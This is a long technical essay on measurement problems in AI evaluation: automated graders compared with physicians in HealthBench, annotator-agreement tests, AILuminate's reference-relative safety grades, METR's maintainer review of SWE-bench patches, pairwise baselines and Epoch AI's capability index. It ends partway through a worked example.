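In the paper's tests, which used models from 2024 and earlier, the possible reduction in labels needed was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also slightly above two when a grader reported probabilities for a model only a little weaker than itself. The theorem doesn't cover the medical example, because the grader agrees with physicians on 84% of answers and the system is right on only 43%, but the factor there is still only 1.92.

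Newer graders have not clearly done better. Fiedler's error rates for Gemma 4 31B marking Gemma 3's mathematics give a factor of about 1.6, even though the grader is considerably more accurate than the model it marked. For Mistral Large the factor is about 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none beat human labels alone when combined with the correction formula, though the stronger ones came closer. PPI++ would have been an easier test, because at its best weight it cannot do worse than the labels alone.

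On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did pass the same test, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader. It may also depend on the human voters, because Lee and colleagues treat each human preference as the truth. If two users would vote differently on the same pair of answers, no grader can agree with both.

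## Automated grading when experts disagree

The formula for correcting a grader's pass rate assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that people can tell which, but physicians who mark medical answers often disagree. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 of these cases, most of them marked by two physicians from a pool of 186. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, ranging from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about asking the patient for missing context.

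### Error, ambiguity and values

Some of this disagreement probably comes from carelessness. A physician misreads an answer or ticks the wrong box, and a second opinion usually corrects the mistake. If three physicians each independently make such mistakes on 10% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%.

Adding physicians doesn't help if the rubric is unclear. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to "refer the patient promptly". Some physicians will accept "see a doctor this week" and others will not, and a panel of 30 will split much as a panel of three does. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks the context to know what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no precise definition. The remedy for either is to supply the missing context or definition and have people mark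 the answers again.

Physicians may also read the criterion the same way and still disagree about which response is better. One might prefer a blunt warning because it may save a life, while another thinks it will frighten many patients needlessly. Rewriting the rubric can impose one of these views but cannot show that it is correct. The evaluator has to report both views or say which one the score reflects.

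A pilot study can roughly separate the causes of disagreement. Slips tend to disappear when the same physician marks the same answer again some weeks later, and disagreements about wording tend to disappear once the wording is fixed. The disagreement that remains after both steps is mostly about values or medical opinion. HealthBench has only one mark per physician for each case, so we cannot tell from its data how much of the 22.5% is due to slips.

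### What a majority label hides

The usual way to check a grader is to treat the majority verdict on each answer as the truth, but this can pick the wrong grader. Suppose ten physicians mark 100 answers. They are unanimous on 50 clear answers and split six to four on 50 contested ones. Grader A follows the majority on every contested answer but gets ten clear ones wrong. Grader B gets all the clear answers right but sides with the minority on 15 contested ones.

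| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the physicians on clear answers | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Matches the majority on contested answers | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Agreement with the majority label | 90% | 85% |
| Average agreement with a single physician | 70% | 77% |

The last row uses all the ratings. For A it is (40 × 1 + 50 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.70, and for B it is (50 × 1 + 35 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.77. Scoring against the majority label penalises every mismatch equally, although A contradicts ten physicians in each of its mismatches and B contradicts six. On average, two of these physicians agree on about 73% of the answers, so A does worse than a typical physician and B does better.

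Even the full set of ratings can hide why raters disagree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating forms usually force people to choose one option when they may think that several are reasonable. For example, raters might have to label two comments as toxic or not toxic. Half the raters are sure that the first comment is toxic and half are sure that it isn't. Every rater thinks the second comment could reasonably count as either, and picks at random. Both comments get a split of about 50–50, even though the raters only hold conflicting opinions about the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices unless the form tells raters what to do when more than one option seems right.

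They therefore recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that is impossible, they suggest asking raters to tick every option they find reasonable, called a *response set*. For each option, one compares the share of people who ticked it with the share of the grader's repeated runs that ticked it, then averages the squared differences. If forced-choice ratings have already been collected, a second round asking both kinds of question on about 100 items is enough to estimate how answers to one kind translate into answers to the other. If that is impossible too, they advise comparing whole distributions of forced choices instead of majority labels, though drafts of the paper differ on which measure of distance to use.

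Which grader looks best can depend on whether it is measured against people's forced choices or against response sets. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best toxicity grader when measured by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small was seventh. Mistral Small came first when measured against response sets, and Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter out matched people's about 30% less well.

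But the team had to estimate the human response sets in this experiment, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. It did this by assuming how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have ticked "toxic". Sonnet remained the best with that probability at zero, but Mistral Small overtook it at 0.3. The team based its range of assumptions on the language models, which it could ask for both forced choices and response sets. Their probabilities ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on this probability, which evaluators rarely measure, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

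The same assumption affects the score of the system under test. When a comment counted as toxic if at least half the raters would tick that option, raising the probability from zero to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

### Comparing a grader with a held-out person

It seems unfair to demand that a grader agree with people more often than another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same set of about 50 to 100 items.

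1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Let ρ_f be the fraction of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h the fraction on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
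4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the example with ten physicians, if each is in the minority equally often, A gets ρ_f = 0.90 and ρ_h = 0.80, while B gets 0.91 and 0.86. Both pass easily with the recommended allowance for experts, and A has the larger lead, even though it was wrong on a fifth of the clear answers. The test counts the items on which a model does better or worse but ignores by how much, so contradicting nine unanimous physicians counts against the model no more than siding with four against five.

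Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read them passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A small Mistral model passed on the consistency of summaries when it clearly should not have. Experts had given the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and the model passed because it also gave the top mark most of the time. Its scores on the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'.

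The allowance ε largely determines which models pass. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly all failed. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts are more expensive. At 0.2, a model can pass on a large enough sample even if the answers on which it does worse than a physician outnumber those on which it does better by almost 20 in every 100. A pass therefore does not mean the model is as good as the physician, though the trade-off may still be sensible.

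A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to label every item, a condition few large datasets meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so if three people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

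They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. This rose to 47% when each model could use whichever prompting method worked best, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

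Passing with the whole pool of annotators can hide a difference of values. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed with the Latinx annotators. These failures are not independent evidence, because they depend on the same people's labels, but the pooled test did not reveal them. Neither version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

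### HealthBench and GDPval

Raw agreement would be a misleading measure for HealthBench because physicians mark 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with a physician 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians agree with each other. OpenAI uses *macro-F1* instead, and later medical benchmarks such as *LiveMedBench* (2026) have adopted it. For each of the two verdicts, one calculates

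F1 = 2a / (2a + d),

where a is the number of cases in which both graders gave that verdict and d is the number in which they disagreed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results.

In round numbers, out of every 100 cases, two HealthBench physicians both mark 66 as met, both mark 12 as not met, and disagree on 22. That gives an F1 of 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", which average 0.69. A grader that marks every case as met gets 0.87 and 0, which average 0.44.

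OpenAI grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer, freely available model, Gemma 4 31B, on the full set of physician labels. Its macro-F1 against individual physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another. A grader can outscore the physicians without superior medical knowledge. If it usually gives the most common verdict, as Grader B did in the earlier example, it agrees with individual physicians more often than they agree with one another.

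A smaller comparison found the opposite. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, checked several graders on 52 of the original English cases. They scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' agreement of 0.728 on the same cases. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the larger study's result holds for graders in general.

The Japanese study also shows why the reference for such comparisons matters. Its two physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final "gold" labels that resolved their disagreements. The scores rise mostly because, when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final label has to match one of them, so on average each gets credit for half the disagreements. A grader that took no part in making the labels doesn't have this advantage, so the study sensibly uses 0.756 as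 its reference line.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by checking each of three senior physicians against the other two, with a fourth to settle disagreements. It accepts an automated grader if the grader's macro-F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the grader's 95% interval includes their average. Under the second condition, a mediocre grader is more likely to pass when there are fewer answers, because the interval is wider. In Omar and colleagues' test, by contrast, too little data makes a model fail.

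GDPval, which OpenAI also published in 2025, covers professional work such as legal documents and engineering designs. Experts from the relevant occupation compare two pieces of work without knowing which came from an AI system. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Tossing a coin would give about 50% agreement if there were no ties, so the grader's agreement above chance is roughly three-quarters of the experts'. Because experts often disagree with each other, a single verdict on a single task is weak evidence of which piece of work is better.

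### Defining the score by its procedure

Another response to disagreement is to define the score by a procedure, as the 1978 scale defines salinity by a measurement procedure rather than by the mass of salt. An evaluator could define a medical score as the percentage of published criteria that a named panel marks as met, by majority vote and under a published rubric. The definition could also name an automated grader, with its version and instructions. Nobody would then have to decide which physician was right, and a mistaken judgment by the panel would not make the score wrong. A laboratory could still get the score wrong, for example by using different instructions.

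*MeditronFO* comes close to this position. When its developers graded OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b on one part of HealthBench, the score was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. They decided to compare models only under the same grader and not to compare their scores with published ones. If the grader is part of the definition, the two scores measure different quantities, and the 6.4-point difference does not mean that either is wrong.

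A published procedure makes scores comparable only if others can carry it out. Any good laboratory can prepare the potassium chloride solution that defines the salinity scale. A grader with public weights is nearly as easy to reproduce, but a panel of physicians is not, because its members retire or change their minds. An evaluator would therefore need to know whether a second panel of similar people gives the same scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of Chinese physicians mark the same 2,750 answers, with 82,500 decisions per group, and reports substantial but uneven agreement between them. Most of the first group were residents and most of the second were more senior, so some of the unevenness may come from experience. Two panels with the same mix of experience would be a fairer test of whether others can reproduce a panel's scores from a description of its members, without recruiting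 the same people.

People concerned with validity object that nobody wants such a score for its own sake. A hospital that chooses a chatbot by its HealthBench score wants sound advice for patients, and it cannot tell from a careful definition of the score whether the chatbot will give that advice. Welty and colleagues call for assessing validity out of the same concern.

The procedure also settles questions of value that users might settle differently. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the grader should decide how to handle borderline cases. The moderator of a children's website may want to remove any comment that is toxic on one reasonable reading, while the moderator of a political forum may not. A majority vote by a fixed panel applies the same rule to both. Publishing all the individual ratings with the score would answer much of this objection, since each user could then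 apply a different rule.

Developers can also train a model to satisfy published criteria, whereas defining salinity by conductivity does not change what is in the sea. Such training may raise the score without improving the advice, and if the criteria define good advice, there are no grounds for calling the higher score wrong.

Oceanographers accepted the salinity convention partly because Cox's group had checked conductivity against density, which they cared about and could measure independently. An AI score needs a similar check against something that neither the panel nor the grader decides. Omar and colleagues did this on a small scale with photographs that already had reference labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

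For medical advice, the counterpart of density might be whether the patient's later diagnosis supported the advice, or whether patients who needed urgent care went to get it. For professional work, it might be how many hours a client spent correcting the result. Evaluators would need these outcomes for only a sample of cases to find out which scoring procedure predicts them best.

Even a sample would be expensive. Suppose one system's advice leads to a bad outcome for 10% of patients and another's for 8%. Each system would need about 1,640 patients for that difference to equal its expanded uncertainty, with a coverage factor of two. Outcomes also depend on what patients do with the advice. They take months to collect, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

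Physicians can use patient outcomes to settle a disagreement about medical facts, such as whether a symptom needed urgent care. But if they disagree about how much needless alarm is acceptable for each emergency caught, they could see the same outcomes for every patient and still grade the answers differently.

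## Scoring AI systems against a reference model or a human solution

An evaluator can compare two systems under the same marking even if physicians cannot agree on the right mark for an answer. Some evaluations therefore use the same grader for a fixed reference and the system under test. A salinometer operator similarly measures Standard Seawater and a sample on the same instrument, so errors that affect both readings equally cancel. In AI evaluation, the reference may be another model or a human-written solution, and the grader may treat it differently from the system under test.

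### How AILuminate sets its grades

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, which tests how well chatbots resist requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. Each hazard has 1,000 practice prompts, which developers can request, and 1,000 secret prompts for the official test, for a total of 24,000. Some prompts are direct requests for harmful help, while others include a simple excuse, such as a claim to be doing safety research. The benchmark doesn't test longer conversations.

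An ensemble of language models marks each response as violating or not violating a written standard. MLCommons keeps the ensemble secret, because a developer who had it could use it to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. To train the ensemble, MLCommons hired two companies to label responses to practice prompts. Three people labelled each response, and the majority label became final. People also rate a small share of responses to check the ensemble's accuracy. MLCommons tuned the ensemble mainly to avoid passing harmful responses, which gives it a high rate of false alarms.

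A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the ensemble marks as violating. Most grades depend on the system's score divided by the reference's score.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

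MLCommons builds its reference from the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two scores, overall and for each hazard, so at least two small open models always earn an overall grade of Good or better. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models got Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested became less safe when prompts were designed to defeat its safeguards.

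Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes that version, but the MLCommons overview page still labels the English and French safety test 1.0. The MLCommons page of French results defines the reference the same way the 2025 paper does.

That definition is a rule for choosing models, so the reference can change while the definition stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to become safer over time. A chatbot with 2% violating responses is graded Good if the reference also has 2%, but Poor if the reference has 0.6%. A relative grade suits a buyer comparing a chatbot with current alternatives, but anyone who wants to know whether chatbots are getting safer needs the underlying percentages.

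Grades for single hazards can also depend on chance. Suppose the reference gives 10 violating responses to the 1,000 prompts for one hazard and a system gives 15. The ratio is 1.5, on the border between Good and Fair. If the two counts are independent, its standard uncertainty is about

1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/15) ≈ 0.6,

so the system could plausibly deserve anything from Very Good to Fair. With 120 and 180 violating responses to all 12,000 prompts, the standard uncertainty falls to about 0.18.

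### Which errors cancel from a ratio

Ghosh and colleagues consider the ensemble's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They argue that these mistakes bias the reference's score in the same way, which greatly reduces their effect on grades. Whether they are right depends on the kind of mistake. Like the medical grader's pass rate, the measured score counts both the responses the grader flags correctly and those it flags by mistake.

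The table shows how different mistakes affect a reference with 2% violating responses and a system with 4%. The true ratio is 2, so the correct grade is Fair.

| Grader's error | Reference | System | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 4.00% | 2.00 | Fair |
| Misses 20% of violations by either | 1.60% | 3.20% | 2.00 | Fair |
| Flags 2% of harmless responses by either | 3.96% | 5.92% | 1.49 | Good |
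| Misses half of the system's violations only | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 | Good |

Missed violations multiply both scores by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, but false alarms add nearly the same amount to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1. A system with 0.8% violating responses should be graded Very Good, but the same false alarms raise its ratio to 0.70 and lower its grade to Good. AILuminate's ensemble errs mainly through false alarms, so the reference probably corrects less of the error than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. How much less depends on how the false-alarm rate compares with the reference's true violation rate.

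Subtraction handles false alarms better. In the third row, the system's score minus the reference's is 1.96 percentage points, close to the true difference of 2. But in the second row the difference is only 1.6. An evaluator therefore needs some human labels to learn which kind of error dominates before choosing between a ratio and a difference.

The Excellent grade doesn't use the reference, so none of the grader's bias cancels out. Its limit of 0.1% allows 12 flagged responses out of 12,000. If the ensemble wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless responses, a chatbot that never broke the rules would get about 24 flags and miss the grade.

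Neither a ratio nor a difference corrects the error in the last row, which might arise if the system phrased harmful advice more politely than the reference did. Metrology institutes had a similar problem when seawater and potassium chloride distorted a salinometer's readings by different amounts. AILuminate compares small open models with large commercial systems, some of which have additional safety filters. In an MLCommons pilot study with images and text, commercial systems tended to explain their refusals or rebut the request, while open ones often expressed uncertainty or gave generic refusals. None of the automatic graders in the pilot accurately matched human judgements. The text benchmark uses a different grader, so the pilot is only a reason to check whether the ensemble's error rates differ between the reference and the systems being tested.

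### Resubmitting human solutions

When the grader is a person, a human solution can show how strict that grader is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this approach to study SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). For each problem, the AI system gets the bug report and the code from before a person fixed the bug. The automated grader then runs tests, including those the developers added with the original fix.

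METR wanted to know whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept changes that passed the tests. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who had written each one. METR normally sent them only changes that had passed and counted the rest as rejected. Maintainers also reviewed some failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one of those problems.

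METR also submitted 47 of the original human solutions. Years earlier, the projects had accepted all of them, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. Judgements of code quality are partly subjective, and the reviewers were working on old code without their usual automatic checks. A model whose code was as good as the human solutions would therefore score about 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this, so 34% becomes 50%.

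After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points, so almost a third of that gap came from strictness that also affected the human solutions. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass. The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

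The 68% figure comes from only 47 solutions, so its expanded uncertainty is about 14 percentage points. A model with a 34% acceptance rate could therefore have an adjusted score from about 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. It doesn't affect the order of the models, because METR divides all their rates by the same number.

Dividing by 0.68 also corrects only for good code that reviewers reject. Human solutions that are all known to be good cannot show how often reviewers accept bad code. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, and 40% of a model's changes are good. Its acceptance rate is

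0.40 × 0.68 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.392,

which becomes 0.58 after division, well above the true 0.40. To measure this second error, METR could have submitted some changes with known faults.

Reviewers might have recognised human solutions that were already in the project, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse. But METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which made the models look better. The human authors had often revised their work after feedback, while each model had one attempt, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so the average depends heavily on the choice of projects. All five models are old by late 2026. The gap seemed to widen with newer models, but not significantly once METR left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark at its release.

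Every human solution passed the automated tests, so the adjustment leaves the test scores unchanged. This doesn't show that the tests are fair, because developers wrote many of them for those solutions. OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict, since they were meant to check one specific change, not every valid solution. Human solutions are a more informative reference for the maintainers' reviews, because maintainers could and did reject some of them.

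FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists among its current evaluations, combines tests with written criteria that a language model applies. A solution that fails any essential check scores zero. Running accepted human solutions through such a grader would show how often it fails good code.

### Choosing a baseline for pairwise tests

In a pairwise test, a judge model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 matches, while comparing each with one fixed baseline takes 21. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, both use a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval reports how often a system's answers beat those of GPT-4-Turbo. In Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer and then rates its preference between the other two on a five-point scale. *Are We on the Right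 Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

Ranking models this way assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to B, it should prefer A to B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval with 20 models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on between 4% and 8% of the questions in the four groups of three models they examined. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was more than 20%.

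Most inconsistencies averaged out over the whole benchmark, but not all did. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. They fairly call fixed baselines unreliable for exact ranks, but even a swap between two closely matched models counts as a change in rank. The usual baseline already put the models in nearly the right order, since comparing all pairs instead raised the rank correlation with human votes only from 0.950 to 0.964, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

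*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, found the same pattern. Switching the baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 changed the win rates but left the ranking largely the same. A win rate of 60% therefore means little unless the baseline is named, even where the order of the models is fairly reliable.

Some baselines do much worse than others. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 baselines on the 750 questions of Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. Depending on the judge, the rank correlation with human votes was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. When all pairs of models were compared directly, switching from the worst judge to the best changed that correlation by 0.18, so the baseline mattered at least as much as the judge.

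An extreme baseline wastes questions. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, which then said little about how the others compared. Suppose the judge gives only wins and losses, and its preferences are consistent. A question distinguishes two models only if the baseline's answer falls between theirs in quality. If a share x of the models beat the baseline on that question, the chance of this for a random pair is about

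2x(1 − x).

The probability that two randomly chosen models receive different verdicts on a question is 0.50 when half the models beat the baseline, but only 0.18 when a tenth do. Arena-Hard's judges also distinguish slight wins from clear ones, so more questions can separate a pair of models. On average, a question separated 61% of pairs with o3 Mini as the baseline, compared with 45% with o3.

If one of two closely matched models does better on 55% of the questions that distinguish them, an evaluator needs 617 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Arena-Hard has 750 questions in total, but the evaluator would need about 1,010 with o3 Mini as the baseline, or about 1,370 with o3, to get 617 that distinguish the models.

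Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mid-ranked model as the baseline, or comparing all pairs if there are only two or three models. Trials with only ten questions were enough to identify the worst baselines, so an evaluator can find a suitable one with little testing. But as models improve, a baseline that was once mid-ranked falls behind and has to be replaced. Standard Seawater does not have this problem, because the ocean's salinity stays close to 35. An AI evaluator has to choose between keeping the old baseline, which allows comparison with earlier results, and adopting a new one that distinguishes new models well.

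### When a reference or grader changes

Companies run many references and graders on their own servers and can update or withdraw them. For a reference, stored answers solve much of the problem. Once a benchmark has the baseline's answers to all its questions, it can compare them with any later model's answers, even if the company has shut the baseline down. Xu and colleagues reused answers that AlpacaEval had already collected. METR likewise reviewed code that Epoch AI had stored, written before Epoch significantly upgraded the software that runs the models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. New runs would have mixed the effect of that upgrade with differences between the models. (About 2% of the stored files were corrupted, so METR had to leave them out.)

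Storing the reference's responses is more useful than storing only its score, because the responses can be re-marked when the grader changes. If an unannounced update halves the false alarm rate of the grader that flags 2% of harmless responses, the system with 4% violating responses now scores 4.96%. Dividing by the reference's old score of 3.96% gives 1.25, which is Good. If the evaluator also re-marks the reference's stored responses, they score 2.98% and the ratio is 1.66, which is Fair. This is still below the true ratio of 2 because some false alarms remain, but the same grader has now marked both sets of responses.

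Regular re-marking can also reveal an unannounced update to the grader. An evaluator could keep 1,000 answers with their original verdicts and have the grader mark them again before each new evaluation. If repeated runs normally change about 10 verdicts and a new run changes 60, the grader or its settings have probably changed. The evaluator can then re-mark older systems' answers too, if someone has kept them.

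If the grader has open weights, no company can withdraw it from people who have a copy. All five judges in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study were open models, and the team published about 900,000 of their judgements, so others can check the results or add new systems. But the same weights can give different answers under different settings. MLCommons treats a system it tests as a new system after any change that affects its responses, including changes to the general instructions or to the setting that controls randomness. The same rule makes sense for references and graders.

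AILuminate uses only models with relatively open weights as its reference but keeps its grader private. Outsiders can practise with an open grader such as Llama Guard, which MLCommons expects to give broadly similar results, but they cannot rerun the official test. They depend on MLCommons to give the benchmark a new version number whenever the grader ensemble changes. MLCommons ties every official score to a version and requires developers who publish results from a withdrawn version to label them obsolete. These rules prevent people from mistaking an old grade for a current one, but they don't convert the old grade to the new scale.

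Stored answers also don't help when the questions change, because the old reference model never answered the new ones. Someone can still run the model on the new questions if its weights are open, but if it ran only on a company's servers, the evaluator has to collect its answers to both the old and new questions before the company withdraws it.

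## Linking AI benchmarks through the models they share

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks. Evaluators then replace it with a harder test, and scores start again near zero. A model that gets 30% on the new test may be far better than one that got 90% on the old one.

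A single test rarely covers the whole range of model ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although the second was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

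Models that have taken both an old test and a new one can link the two. If those models average 85% on the old test and 25% on the new one, the new test is harder, and the scores indicate by how much. Educational testers use similar methods, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give every AI model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

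score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it is steep if the questions are about equally hard.

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. The last row of the table follows from the formula.

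| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Points needed to go from 10% to 90% | about 55 | about 21 |

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models would go from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI in a year and a half, and on WeirdML in about four years.

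In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, since most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. Fixing the scale left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

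The ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores cannot determine the scale completely. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also changes nothing, because

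(α/2)(2C − 2D) = α(C − D).

The first of these means that the scale has no natural zero, and the second that it has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues supplied both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch fixes two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any other capability C then becomes

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 has 2.65 and o3 has 2.51. The formula gives o3 an ECI of 130 + 20 × 0.70 / 0.84, or 146.7. Epoch's later table lists 147.1, although it uses more data and a different fitting method.

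The seawater offset table needs only a zero, because the 1978 salinity formula already supplies the unit. ECI's zero and unit are both arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores has no meaning, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. The two fixed models' scores have no uncertainty because they are set by definition, and the intervals for all other models describe their position relative to these two. Epoch AI says it may revisit the choice, and a change would alter every number on the scale but not the predicted benchmark scores.

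### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
| Model C | – | 60% |

Solving the formula for the gap between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the score. Let both tests have a slope of 0.1 and put A at 100. The other values follow in turn:

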